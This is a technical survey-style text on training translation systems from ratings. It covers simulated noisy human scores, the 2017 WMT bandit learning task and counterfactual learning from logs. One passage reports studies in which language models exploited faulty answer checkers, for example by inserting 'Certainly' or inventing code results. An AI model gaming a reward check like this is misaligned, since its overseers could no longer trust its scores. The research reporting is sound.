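On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation σ(s) is 0.64s − 0.02 for scores s below 50 and 67 − 0.67s for scores of 50 and above. The researchers fitted these two lines to human evaluations of 7,200 translated sentences, each rated by several paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They treated a sentence's average rating as its true score and measured how far individual ratings differed from it. Raters agreed on very bad and very good translations, but a translation with an average of 50 could easily receive anything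 from 20 to 80. The factor λ scales the variance, and λ = 1 matches the human data.

The example has a score of 34 on this scale, so σ is about 21.7. With λ = 1, two thirds of its ratings fall between 0.12 and 0.56. About 6 per cent fall below zero, which a real rating scale would not allow.

**Skewed ratings.** The program raises the score to a power:

s′ = s^ρ

The rater is harsh when ρ is above 1 and generous when ρ is below 1. The example gets a score of 0.12 with ρ = 2 and 0.58 with ρ = 0.5.

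| Simulated fault | Setting | Score received for a true score of 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | g = 10 | 0.30 |
| Coarse | g = 5 | 0.40 |
| Coarse | g = 1 | 0 |
| Inconsistent | λ = 0.2 | 0.24 to 0.44, two times in three |
| Inconsistent | λ = 1 | 0.12 to 0.56, two times in three |
| Inconsistent | λ = 5 | −0.15 to 0.83, two times in three |
| Generous | ρ = 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Harsh | ρ = 2 | 0.12 |
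| Harsh | ρ = 4 | 0.01 |

The human data behind the noise model came from an easier task than the one a website's users would face. The workers judged how well the output expressed the meaning of a reference translation, so they didn't need to know the source language. Users would have no reference and might well disagree more. The measured spread also combines lasting differences between workers, such as one who always rates low, with changes in how the same worker would rate the same sentence on another day. The simulation treats both as fresh random noise in every round, which is reasonable if each sentence goes to a randomly chosen rater, but not if a few people rate everything.

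### Results with undistorted scores

The experiments used TED talks translated from German and Chinese into English. For each language, the researchers trained a translation network for roughly ten passes over about 190,000 sentences with references. They trained the critic on the same sentences, using scored translations sampled from the network. In the bandit stage, the network translated each of about 166,000 sentences once and received one score per translation. This is far fewer than the 755,000 scores used for the largest gain on news in the Heidelberg experiments. Even so, a person taking ten seconds per rating would need about 460 hours to provide them.

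The group repeated every experiment five times and used two measures. Per-sentence BLEU is the average score of the translations the system produced while learning, so it represents what users would have experienced. Held-out BLEU measures the final system on a separate test set, where the system always picks its most likely next word instead of sampling. For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting system for one pass on the same sentences with their reference translations.

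| Starting system and measure | Start | Gain from references | Gain from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, fully trained: per-sentence | 38.26 | 0.07 | 2.82 |
| German, fully trained: held-out | 24.94 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Chinese, fully trained: per-sentence | 32.79 | 0.36 | 1.08 |
| Chinese, fully trained: held-out | 13.73 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| German, one pass of training: per-sentence | 19.15 | 2.94 | 7.07 |
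| German, one pass of training: held-out | 19.63 | 3.94 | 1.61 |
| Chinese, one pass of training: per-sentence | 14.77 | 1.11 | 3.60 |
| Chinese, one pass of training: held-out | 9.34 | 2.31 | 0.92 |

Learning from scores gave higher per-sentence BLEU than training on references in all four comparisons, but higher held-out BLEU only for the fully trained German system. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations for the per-sentence result. The fully trained networks may have reached their capacity, so more examples no longer helped. Learning from scores also optimises per-sentence BLEU directly, while training on references optimises the probability of the reference.

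The overlap in the data is a simpler explanation for the results of the fully trained systems. Nearly all the bandit sentences had already been used in the first stage, so training on their references was close to an eleventh pass over the same text. A comparison on new sentences would probably have favoured references more, and the researchers cautioned that the result might change if the two stages used different kinds of text.

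Per-sentence BLEU can also rise without any change in the translation the system ranks first. The system samples its translations while learning, and it draws fewer bad ones once training has concentrated probability on words that were already likely, an effect that Choshen and colleagues described. This may explain part of the large gap between the German system's gains after one pass of training, which were 7.07 points in per-sentence BLEU and 1.61 in held-out BLEU. The Maryland experiments lacked the constant-reward control that Kiegeland and Kreutzer later ran, so held-out BLEU is the better evidence that the system learned to translate.

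After five passes over the bandit sentences, the per-sentence gains had risen further, to 6.73 points for the fully trained German system and 4.56 for the Chinese one. This requires five ratings of each sentence, and the researchers noted that not every application could collect them.

### Results with distorted scores

The group tested each distortion separately, again on the fully trained systems. Rounding did not measurably reduce per-sentence BLEU when the scale had at least six values. With fewer values the gain shrank steadily, so a five-star scale is slightly too coarse to avoid a loss. Even with only two values, the systems improved by at least a point, which for Chinese is nearly all of the 1.08 points gained with exact scores.

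Most sentence BLEU scores are closer to zero than to one, so the simulated scales were less informative than their number of values suggests. The upper values on a six-value scale often went unused, and most translations got a zero on a two-value scale. A person rating with five stars can use the whole range.

Inconsistency did the most damage. With about 20 per cent of the variance in the human data, the systems kept all of their gain. At the full human level they lost about 30 per cent of it, and beyond that the gain fell quickly, although the systems still ended above their starting point. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that realistic noise does not significantly reduce performance. This is a fair description of the German system's total score, where the loss is less than a point out of about 41, but that loss is almost a third of what the system learned from the ratings.

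Skew mattered less. For most settings the gain was at least 90 per cent of its undistorted size, and generous raters reduced it by at most 7 per cent. Only extremely harsh raters (ρ = 4) made a large difference, reducing the gain by 35 per cent in the worst case, which was Chinese. At that setting, scores of 0.34 and 0.53 become 0.01 and 0.08, so the ratings barely separate a mediocre translation from a worse one, and most of the signal comes from a few very good translations.

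Held-out BLEU followed a similar pattern, with clear losses only for very coarse, very harsh or very noisy scores.

The task was easier because the program distorted scores only in the bandit stage, after the critic had learned to predict undistorted BLEU on almost the same sentences. A company that starts collecting ratings could also train a critic on BLEU first, but its customers' ratings would differ from BLEU in ways the company doesn't know beforehand.

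### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A short calculation helps interpret the 2017 results. Suppose many people rate the same translation y, and let f(y) be their average rating. The average update of the translation network depends only on f, and equals the gradient of the expected reward from the previous section with f in place of the reward. If f(y) equals the true quality r(y), the scatter of individual ratings makes single updates less accurate but doesn't change the direction of learning. If people rate every translation of a sentence 0.2 too low, perhaps because the topic bores them, the direction is also unchanged, because a constant multiplied by ∇log p averages to zero. But if f(y) = r(y) + d(y), where the error d depends on the translation itself, the system learns to maximise r + d.

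At human-level noise, single ratings of "violent storm above the capital" (0.34) and "heavy storm over the capital" (0.53) put them in the wrong order about 31 per cent of the time. Averaging sixteen ratings of each reduces this to about 2 per cent.

Collecting more ratings does not correct a bias that the raters share. Nguyen and colleagues considered raters who know only English as a cheap source of feedback. These raters cannot tell that "heavy thunderstorm over the harbour" puts the storm in the wrong place, so they would rate it as highly as the correct translation. If they found it slightly more natural, a system that learned from a million of their ratings would make this mistake more reliably than one that learned from a thousand.

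For ratings that only mark a translation as good or bad, the effect of random errors has a simple formula. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic scoring, write the average rating as

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × r

where r is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, ρ⁺ is the share of bad outputs that pass, and ρ⁻ is the share of good ones that fail. Subtracting the average reward removes the first term. The factor in brackets, J, shrinks the signal. If raters err 20 per cent of the time in each direction, J is 0.6. At J = 0 the ratings contain no information, and below zero the system learns the opposite of what it should.

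Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, proved for a simple form of reinforcement learning that such errors multiply the number of samples needed by at most about 1/J², which is 2.8 for J = 0.6 and 25 for J = 0.2. They also showed how to correct the rewards when the error rates are known. With 20 per cent errors both ways, a rating of 1 becomes 1.33 and a rating of 0 becomes −0.33, which restores the correct average but increases the variance. The correction assumes that the errors depend only on the true quality, so it would not remove the English-only raters' preference for a fluent mistake.

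A system whose learning is only slowed would therefore catch up with enough ratings. The Maryland systems had one pass over the data, so the slower learning left them with a gain about 30 per cent smaller. Gupta and Joshi found the same in recent work on language models: random errors mostly slow training, but they also lower the final accuracy when the amount of training is fixed. In one study they cover, a model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent with a checker that reversed its verdict on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.85 per cent with a correct checker. A different model collapsed when 30 per cent of the verdicts were reversed, although J is still 0.4 at that rate and the formula predicts only slower learning.

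*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors by training language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When a program marked answers wrongly at random, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as good. They also recovered when the program rejected correct answers in a certain format, because they learned to avoid the format. But when the program accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of mostly correct solutions and then stopped improving, since nearly every answer earned a full reward. When the accepted word was "python", they began writing code with invented results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Very few of the wrong answers passed at the start of training, so measuring the error rate beforehand would not have predicted the collapse.

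Even random errors can become systematic if a model learns from the ratings first. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback on language models, reversed 25 per cent of its simulated raters' choices. The developers found that this noise caused most of the over-optimisation in their experiments. Over-optimisation occurs when a language model trained against a reward model stops improving by the raters' own standard. Without the added noise, results kept improving as the number of samples grew. A likely reason is that a reward model fitted to a limited number of noisy ratings learns their random errors as fixed preferences, which the language model can then exploit.

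Of the three faults in the Maryland simulation, only inconsistency averages out fully. Rounding to the six-value scale always turns 0.34 into 0.4, however many ratings the system collects. Skew also distorts the average. Suppose one choice of word always leads to a score of 0.34, and another leads to 0.60 half the time and 0.04 the other half. The first has the better average, 0.34 against 0.32, but a harsh rater with ρ = 2 changes the averages to 0.12 and 0.18, and the system moves towards the riskier word. The harm is limited because neither rounding nor skew ever ranks a worse translation above a better one, so a system that settles on one translation per sentence would still have no reason to abandon the best one.

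The simulation included no error tied to features of the translation, such as its length, its fluency, or a word that raters favour. It showed that the algorithm tolerates the errors that a calculation suggests it should, and measured how much they reduced its performance. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged another simplification, that the noise depended on a translation's score but not on the source sentence. Translations of a greeting and of a complicated forty-word sentence therefore received equally noisy ratings if they had the same BLEU score. If people disagree more about long or technical sentences, their ratings are less informative for the sentences where a translation system has the most to learn. The 7,200 human-rated sentences were used only to set the size of the noise, and no person rated any translation that these systems produced.

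## 2017: the shared task on Amazon product descriptions

In spring 2017, Amazon and Heidelberg University organised a shared task at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. WMT's shared tasks give research groups the same data so that they can compare methods. Teams started with German-to-English systems trained mainly on news and adapted them to Amazon product descriptions. Each system translated 1,297,974 sentences, one after another, and had to learn from a single score for one translation of each. By contrast, the Heidelberg and Maryland groups could go through the same sentences as often as they liked in their own experiments.

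### The scoring service

Teams connected to one of three versions of a service on Amazon's cloud. They could test the connection on a version with 48 sentences and tune their systems on a development version with 40,000 sentences, in several passes if needed. The competition version gave every team the full sequence in the same order. WMT (2017) had announced a score combining several measures of quality, but the organisers, Sokolov and colleagues, used only sentence BLEU against a hidden reference.

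The preliminary timetable scheduled learning to start on 25 April and teams to receive their results on 26 May. To finish within those 31 days, a system running continuously had to translate a sentence, wait for the score and update about every two seconds. Several runs did not finish, and the organisers published totals only for those that did.

### Short fragments and loose references

Product descriptions are short and irregular. The German sentences averaged 6.6 tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks), compared with 23 in the text the teams used to train their first systems. Even after the organisers had removed every sentence with more than one number, about 6 per cent of the German tokens did not occur in the training text, partly because of long product numbers and brand names.

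The references were post-edits by Amazon's editors, who corrected mistranslations and also followed rules for making the website pleasant to read. They fixed typing errors, spelled out abbreviations and deleted irrelevant details, so a correct, literal translation could differ a lot from the reference.

In about half of the sentence pairs, the original translation had gone in the other direction. A system had translated an English description into German, and an editor had corrected the German. The organisers swapped the two sides, so the edited German became the source and the English original became the reference, mistakes included. They did this on purpose, to imitate the noise in real applications. Three of their examples show the range:

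| German source | Hidden reference | Origin of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| schwarz gr.xxl / xxxl | black, size xxl/xxxl | The editor spelled out "gr.", short for *Größe* (size), and corrected the source |
| brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden | 40 hour minimum burn time | The editor rewrote the phrase for readability |
| für starke, glänzende nägel | great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine | Swapped pair with a faulty English original |

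The damage to the scores could be severe. Wisniewski (2017), in *LIMSI Submission for WMT'17 Shared Task on Bandit Learning*, reported that his system translated the first example as "black gr.xxl / xxxl" and received a score of 0.036. Three of the output's four tokens match the reference, as does one of its three pairs of adjacent tokens, but no longer sequence matches. With 0.01 in place of the zero counts, the geometric mean of the precisions is (0.75 × 0.33 × 0.005 × 0.01)^¼, or 0.059. Because the output has four tokens and the reference has six, the brevity penalty multiplies this by 0.61, which gives 0.036.

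Another sentence, *einfach genial und absolut cool !*, became "simply brilliant and totally cool !" and scored 0.009. A six-token output gets this score when two of its tokens match the reference but no adjacent pair does, so the wording of the hidden reference must have been different. Copying the product code "00603.117 , bt ." unchanged scored a perfect 1.

These errors do not average out as the random disagreement in the Maryland simulation does. A system can learn the editors' general habits, such as writing "size" for "gr.", but it cannot predict a rewording that depends on one editor's taste.

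### Three measures of success

The teams could start with any translation system, which made it hard to tell whether a good result came from the learning algorithm or the initial system. Sokolov and colleagues therefore used three measures.

**Cumulative reward** is the sum of the sentence scores, C = Σ Δ(t_k), where t_k is the system's translation in round k and Δ(t_k) is its score. It reflects the quality users would have seen, including the bad translations the system tried while exploring. It doesn't show whether the system learned anything, because a strong system that never changes can get the highest total.

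**Regret** compares the system with an "oracle", a system that the organisers trained on the references of the competition sentences:

R = (1/K) Σ (Δ(t*_k) − Δ(t_k))

Here t*_k is the oracle's translation and K is the number of rounds so far. R falls over time if the system learns and stays roughly level if it does not. However, R averages over all past rounds, so it reacts slowly to recent improvement. At the end of the sequence, regret ranks the systems in the same order as cumulative reward, since the oracle's total is the same for every system.

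Regret depends on the choice of oracle, and the organisers trained two, one statistical and one neural. They did not say which one they used for their published curves. Kreutzer reprinted the graph in her doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* (2020), and its axis runs from 0.19 to 0.31. The best entry averaged 0.19 per sentence, the statistical oracle 0.38 and the neural one 0.60. Every entry would have had a regret above 0.40 against the neural oracle, so only the statistical oracle fits the graph.

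**Held-out score** measures progress on a fixed set of 4,000 sentences, which the service sent twelve times during the sequence. The first block showed the starting system's quality, and the last showed its final quality. Another 113,634 sentences came between each pair of consecutive blocks, for a total of 11 × 113,634 + 12 × 4,000 = 1,297,974. This measure distinguishes learning from a good starting system, but the systems were still exploring when they translated the blocks, so their scores understate what they could have achieved by always choosing their best translation. If the service returned scores for these sentences as it did for others, the set was not truly held out, because a system could learn from it twelve times.

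### Expected loss and random changes to the weights

The organisers entered six learning systems, five of which used the expected loss method. Two of these five were statistical systems that subtracted the running average of the scores and differed only in which standard method they used to adjust the step size, Adam or Adadelta. The other three were neural. WNMT-EL had a vocabulary of whole words, while BNMT-EL and BNMT-EL-CV built rare words from fragments. BNMT-EL-CV also subtracted the running average.

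Since bad samples now counted against a system, the neural learners stopped exploring after a while. A neural network can divide its scores for the next word by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, so the top word gets nearly all the probability. The temperature started at 1, and from round 700,000 the organisers lowered it by 1 per cent per round. After another 229 rounds it was 0.1, which turns a choice between two words at 60 and 40 per cent into one at 98 and 2.

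They also multiplied the learning rate by the temperature in every round, so it shrank much faster, to less than a thousandth of its value within 37 rounds. If the organisers ran the schedule as printed, the neural systems had practically stopped learning by the time they translated the last 46 per cent of the sentences.

The sixth system was statistical and used zeroth-order optimisation, which needs only scores and never calculates how the weights affect a translation's probability. In each round, it adds random numbers to the weights and outputs the translation that ranks first under the changed weights. If the score beats the average so far, the original weights move towards the random change, and otherwise they move away from it:

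w ← w + (γ / μ) (r(ŷ) − r̄) u

Here u is a vector of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a normal distribution. The factor μ sets the size of the change, and ŷ is the translation that ranks first under w + μu. As before, γ is the step size, r the reward and r̄ the running average.

This example uses the three headline translations from the earlier sections, with weights of 1 for fluency and 0 for word choice, an average reward of 0.31, and γ and μ both equal to 1. If the random numbers are (−0.3, 0.9), the changed weights are (0.7, 0.9). The translation "heavy thunderstorm over the capital" then ranks first and earns 1, so the original weights move to (0.79, 0.62). If the random numbers are (0.3, −0.2), "heavy storm over the capital" stays first and earns 0.16. This is below the average reward, so the original weights move slightly in the opposite direction from the random numbers,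 to (0.96, 0.03). Both updates give more weight to word choice, which the correct translation needs to rank first.

The dueling-bandit algorithm of 2015 also tried random changes, but it needed two scores per round. Comparing a single score with the average avoids this. This approach also rewards the top-ranked translation, which the finished system will output, while the expected loss method optimises the average over everything the system might sample.

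The drawback is that a random change to all the weights gets only one score. *Sparse Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization with an Application to Bandit Structured Prediction* (Sokolov, Hitschler and Riezler, 2018) gives a bound on the number of rounds that grows with the cube of the number of weights. It shows that changing only the weights relevant to the current sentence replaces the number of weights in the bound with the much smaller number of active features. On a task of finding noun phrases, where about 0.25 per cent of 1.5 million features were active, this raised the test score of the one-score version from 0.819 to 0.869 out of 1. A method that used gradients reached 0.908.

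In the same work, they reranked French-to-English translations with only fourteen features, so they did not need to leave any out. Starting from 25.7 BLEU, the zeroth-order method reached 26.6 with one score per round and 27.3 with two, compared with 26.3 for expected loss. But the expected loss algorithm in that comparison did not subtract an average, unlike the one in the competition, where the zeroth-order system finished behind both statistical expected loss systems.

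### Maryland and LIMSI

The University of Maryland entered two kinds of system, which Sharaf, Feng and colleagues (2017) described in *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task*. One adapted to product descriptions without using any scores. The team fetched German sentences from the servers in advance and trained two language models, one on these sentences and one on the general German text. For each German sentence in the 4.5 million general translation pairs, they subtracted the second model's cross-entropy, which is higher when a model predicts a sentence poorly, from the first's. A low difference meant the sentence resembled a product description. They trained the translation system only on the pairs with the lowest differences.

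On the development server, using all the pairs gave an average score of 18.70 out of 100, while the best selection, 30 per cent of the pairs, gave 20.16. Maryland lacked the access keys to run every version separately through the full sequence, so it submitted a mixture in which one of six fixed systems, chosen at random, translated each sentence. The six systems' averages ranged from 18.07 to 20.13.

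Maryland's other systems used the actor-critic algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues. The team pretrained the critic on 320,000 scored translations collected from the development server. On development data, sampling translations initially lowered the system's score by about 3 points compared with always choosing the most likely word, and the system took about 40,000 sentences to recover. The competition server allowed only one sentence at a time, but neural networks train more steadily on batches, so the team stored the scores until it had enough for a batch. A bug in this workaround sent some translations in the wrong order, and they scored close to zero. The published totals include none of these runs.

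LIMSI, a French computer science laboratory, treated the whole translation system as the arm of the slot machine. Its seed system, trained on general text, stayed fixed. An adapted system used a linear model that predicted the score of a candidate translation from 32 features, and kept improving this model as scores came in. For each sentence, an algorithm called UCB1 chose the system j with the highest value of

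x̄_j + √(2 ln t / n_j)

where x̄_j is the system's average score, n_j the number of sentences it has translated, and t the number of rounds so far. The second term favours a system that has had few chances. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the seed system has an average of 0.17 over 900 sentences, and the adapted one 0.12 over 100. Their values are 0.29 and 0.49, so the weaker system gets the next sentence. As rounds accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the better average wins.

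Wisniewski reported that the seed system alone collected 6,970 points on the development data, while UCB1 collected 6,534, having chosen the worse, adapted system for 9 per cent of the sentences. Two variants also scored below the seed system, one that skipped the misleading very low and perfect scores when training the predictor and one that added more random exploration. The predictor's mean squared error was about 0.06, equivalent to a typical error of 0.24, which is larger than the average score. A predictor this inaccurate can hardly choose between similar translations of the same sentence. *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback* (2020) later made choosing among complete systems its main subject.

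### The totals and the organisers' conclusion

The table gives the published totals and the average per sentence, multiplied by 100. The last column compares each learner with the same system without learning.

| System | Total | Average | Change from static version |
|---|---|---|---|
| German text copied unchanged | 64,482 | 4.97 | |
| Statistical, static | 229,622 | 17.69 | |
| Statistical, expected loss (Adam) | 225,535 | 17.38 | −0.31 |
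| Statistical, expected loss (Adadelta) | 214,399 | 16.52 | −1.17 |
| Statistical, zeroth-order | 208,465 | 16.06 | −1.63 |
| Statistical oracle | 499,578 | 38.49 | +20.80 |
| Neural with word fragments, static | 222,066 | 17.11 | |
| BNMT-EL | 237,663 | 18.31 | +1.20 |
| BNMT-EL-CV | 212,703 | 16.39 | −0.72 |
| Neural oracle | 780,580 | 60.14 | +43.03 |
| WNMT-EL | 115,098 | 8.87 | no static version listed |
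| Winner of the 2016 news task, static | 139,668 | 10.76 | |
| Maryland, mixture of six static systems | 248,333 | 19.13 | |

Maryland's own figures support the sentence count of 1,297,974. The averages of its six systems have a mean of 19.13, the same as the official total divided by that count.

Sokolov and colleagues concluded that both statistical and neural learners had shown promising results and could outperform their static versions. Kreutzer repeated this conclusion in 2020 and took it as confirmation of the earlier simulations on a more realistic task. But by total score, only one of the five learners, BNMT-EL, beat its static baseline. The three statistical learners and the neural system that subtracted the average all finished below theirs. The organisers published a single total per system, without repeated runs, so it is also unclear how much of BNMT-EL's 1.20 points a second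 run would reproduce.

Cumulative reward includes the low scores from a learner's early exploration, so a system could end up better than its baseline and still have a lower total. Scores on the held-out sentences should reveal such an improvement. The static systems stayed ahead of the learners throughout the competition in BLEU over the whole set, but learners such as BNMT-EL caught up in average sentence BLEU. The two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions because the average counts a three-word fragment as much as a full sentence, while BLEU over the whole set gives longer text more weight. The organisers preferred the sentence average because the systems had learned from sentence BLEU, although that measure also gave "simply brilliant and totally cool" a score of 0.009.

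The result for BNMT-EL-CV is surprising, because subtracting the average had added more than a point in Heidelberg's earlier neural experiments, and the organisers had found it helpful while tuning their systems for the competition. A possible reason is that a running average penalises good translations of hard sentences, and the loose references made many sentences hard. With an average of about 0.17, a good translation that scores 0.01 counts as −0.16. These penalties cancel out when the same sentence is sampled many times, but here most sentences appeared only once.

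Raw rewards may also have concentrated probability on likely words faster, the effect Choshen and colleagues described. This could help BNMT-EL beat BNMT-EL-CV, but it would not by itself make the system better than a static version, which did not need to sample. So some of the 1.20 points probably reflect real learning.

Even so, BNMT-EL closed less than 3 per cent of the gap between its static version and the neural oracle. That gap exaggerates how much BNMT-EL could have learned from the scores, because the oracle had trained on the references used to score it and could partly memorise them. Maryland's data selection is a more practical comparison. It used German product sentences and old translation pairs to raise the average on the competition server by 1.48 points, from 18.65 to 20.13. BNMT-EL gained less from 1.3 million scores, which would take a person about 3,600 hours to provide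 at ten seconds each. The two gains were measured on different systems, and the methods could in principle be combined. Maryland tried this, but the bug spoiled its test.

The competition apparently took place only once. WMT (2018) listed no bandit learning task, and Kreutzer's thesis describes only the 2017 edition. The organisers had wanted teams in a second edition to learn from stored feedback, which would have simplified the service and allowed training in batches.

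## 2017: learning from stored ratings of an older system

A company that runs a translation service usually keeps a record of its system's translations and how users reacted. A new system can learn from this record, whereas in the Amazon competition each system chose its own translations and learned from every score as it arrived. According to Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, companies avoid such live learning because customers would see the poor translations that the system tries out, updates would add delay, and companies want to test a new version offline before they release it. Lawrence's doctoral thesis, *Response-Based and Counterfactual Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks in NLP* (2018), adds that a live system could get worse without anyone noticing, especially if some users gave false ratings on purpose. With stored ratings,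 developers can also try several algorithms on the same data.

Each entry in such a log holds a source sentence, the translation that the old system showed, and its score. Off-policy learning, also called counterfactual learning, uses the log to train a new system. The log only has ratings for translations that the old system showed. The new system would have shown different ones, so its developers have to estimate how well it would have done.

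### Correcting for the old system's choices

If the old system sampled its translations at random, a standard correction exists. It is called inverse propensity scoring, and a propensity is the probability with which the old system chose the translation in the log. Write p₀ for the old system's probabilities, p_w for the new system's, and r_t for the score of translation y_t of sentence x_t. The estimate of the new system's average reward over n log entries is

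V_IPS = (1/n) Σ_t r_t × p_w(y_t | x_t) / p₀(y_t | x_t)

The fraction gives more weight to translations that the new system would choose more often than the old one did, and less weight to those it would choose less often. To see why this works, take a single source sentence and average over the old system's random choices:

Σ_y p₀(y | x) × r(y) × p_w(y | x) / p₀(y | x) = Σ_y p_w(y | x) r(y)

The old probabilities cancel, which leaves the expected reward of the new system. For example, suppose the old system chose between two translations of the German headline:

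| Translation | Score | Old probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy storm over the capital | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| heavy thunderstorm over the capital | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 |

The new system's true average is 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.748. If the log holds ten entries, eight with "storm" and two with "thunderstorm", the plain average of the scores is 0.328. Inverse propensity scoring gives (8 × 0.16 × 0.375 + 2 × 1 × 3.5) / 10 = 0.748, the true average.

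The estimate is right on average, but with a small log it can be far from the true value. With three "thunderstorm" entries instead of two, it would be 1.09, which is higher than any possible score, and with one it would be 0.40. Very small propensities make this worse. Lawrence gives an example in which the old system chose a translation with probability 0.001. If the new system is certain to choose it, a single score of 0.3 counts as 300.

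### When the old system always shows its top choice

Commercial translation systems normally show only the translation they rank highest. This is deterministic logging, and under it every propensity is 1. Dividing by 1 corrects nothing, and the estimate becomes

V_DPM = (1/n) Σ_t r_t × p_w(y_t | x_t)

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) call this deterministic propensity matching in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*. In the example, the log would now contain "heavy storm" ten times and "heavy thunderstorm" never. The estimate for the new system would be 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048, although the true average is still 0.748.

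The missing 0.7 is the reward that the new system would earn from the translation nobody rated. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for lists of products or videos, where the estimate falls short by exactly the reward the new system would earn from outputs the old one never showed. The paper's solution relies on users sometimes clicking items further down a list, so it does not carry over to a translation service that shows a single translation.

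More data would not help, because ten million log entries with "heavy storm" would look the same whether readers would love or hate "heavy thunderstorm". Langford, Strehl and Wortman showed in *Exploration Scavenging* (2008) that evaluating a new system can be impossible when the old one chose its outputs based on the input, as every translation system must. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims found in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) that existing learning algorithms can fail badly when some outputs had no chance of being logged. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues proposed returning to live exploration, but only for the outputs missing from the log.

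### Two ways to maximise the wrong thing

Training a system to maximise V_DPM causes a second problem. All the scores are positive, so the easiest way to increase the total is to raise the probability of every logged translation, good or bad. In live learning, better translations of the same sentence gradually take probability from worse ones, but this can't happen with a deterministic log because it has only one translation per sentence.

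The table uses an example log of three different sentences whose translations scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. It gives the values of two objectives for five versions of a new system. The second objective, reweighting, divides by the sum of the new system's probabilities instead of by the number of log entries.

| New system | Probability of the translation scored 0.9 | Scored 0.8 | Scored 0.2 | V_DPM | Reweighted |
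|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Keeps all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Drops the bad one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Keeps only the best | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Barely keeps the best | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.90 |

V_DPM gives a higher value to a system that keeps all three translations than to a more sensible one that drops only the bad translation. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler prove that this holds for any log with positive scores, and that the same flaw affects inverse propensity scoring with sampled translations. A translation with a score of 0 has no effect, so the system cannot learn to avoid it.

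The preference also depends on how the developers record the scores. If they recorded a loss of 1 minus the score and minimised the total, the system would learn to give all three logged translations a probability of zero, even though the ratings would carry the same information.

Reweighting, which Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler call DPM+R, removes this first flaw:

V_DPM+R = Σ_t r_t × p_w(y_t | x_t) / Σ_t p_w(y_t | x_t)

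This is a weighted average of the scores, so it lies between the lowest and highest score in the log. Raising the probability of a bad translation now lowers the average. Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the result, so it no longer matters whether the scores run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. Reweighting also makes the estimate vary less for sampled logs. In the earlier example with three "thunderstorm" entries, it gives 0.83 instead of 1.09.

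However, the highest weighted average comes from keeping only the best-rated translation, as the last two rows of the table show. The second proof by Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler shows that the objective reaches its maximum as soon as every translation below the top score has a probability of zero and at least one with the top score has a probability above zero. A system trained this way would give zero probability to a translation that scored 0.8, and could give the best one a probability of only 1 per cent.

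Stopping training early, when the score on a separate set of sentences starts to fall, keeps the system from reaching this extreme. But it does not control which translations replace the abandoned ones. The probability taken from the translation that scored 0.8 has to go to other translations of that sentence, which nobody has rated and which could be worse than anything the old system showed.

Another option is to subtract the average score, as in the neural experiments. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, recommend this to discourage low-scoring outputs. In the example the average is 0.63, so the scores become 0.27, 0.17 and −0.43, and maximising V_DPM keeps the first two translations and drops the third. The system still gets no information about what to use instead.

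### Adding a reward model

The second remedy of Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler fills this gap with a guess. They train a reward model on the log to predict the score of any translation, including translations that the old system never showed. Their doubly controlled objective combines its predictions with the logged scores:

V_DC = (1/n) Σ_t [ (r_t − ĉ r̂(x_t, y_t)) × p̄_t + ĉ Σ_y r̂(x_t, y) p_w(y | x_t) ]

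Here r̂ is the predicted score, and p̄_t is the new system's probability for the logged translation divided by the average of these probabilities over the log. The last term is the score the new system would get on sentence x_t if all the predictions were correct. It covers every candidate translation, so the new system can gain by moving probability to a translation missing from the log. The first term corrects the predictions where a real score exists. It is positive if the logged translation scored higher than predicted and negative if it scored lower.

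The number ĉ sets how much the objective relies on the reward model. The simple version, DC, fixes it at 1, while ĉDC uses ĉ = Cov(r, r̂) / Var(r̂), the value that minimises the variance of the corrected scores. The reward model acts as a control variate, like the average reward in the neural experiments. If the predicted and actual scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best ĉ removes a quarter of the variance.

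In the log of three translations, suppose each sentence also has one alternative translation that no one rated, and the model predicts scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 for the logged translations and 0.5 for every alternative. With ĉ = 1, keeping all three logged translations is worth 0.63, keeping only the best is worth 0.70, and keeping the two good ones is worth 0.77. Keeping the two good ones, the sensible choice, now has the highest value because dropping the translation rated 0.8 means replacing it with one that the model expects to score 0.5.

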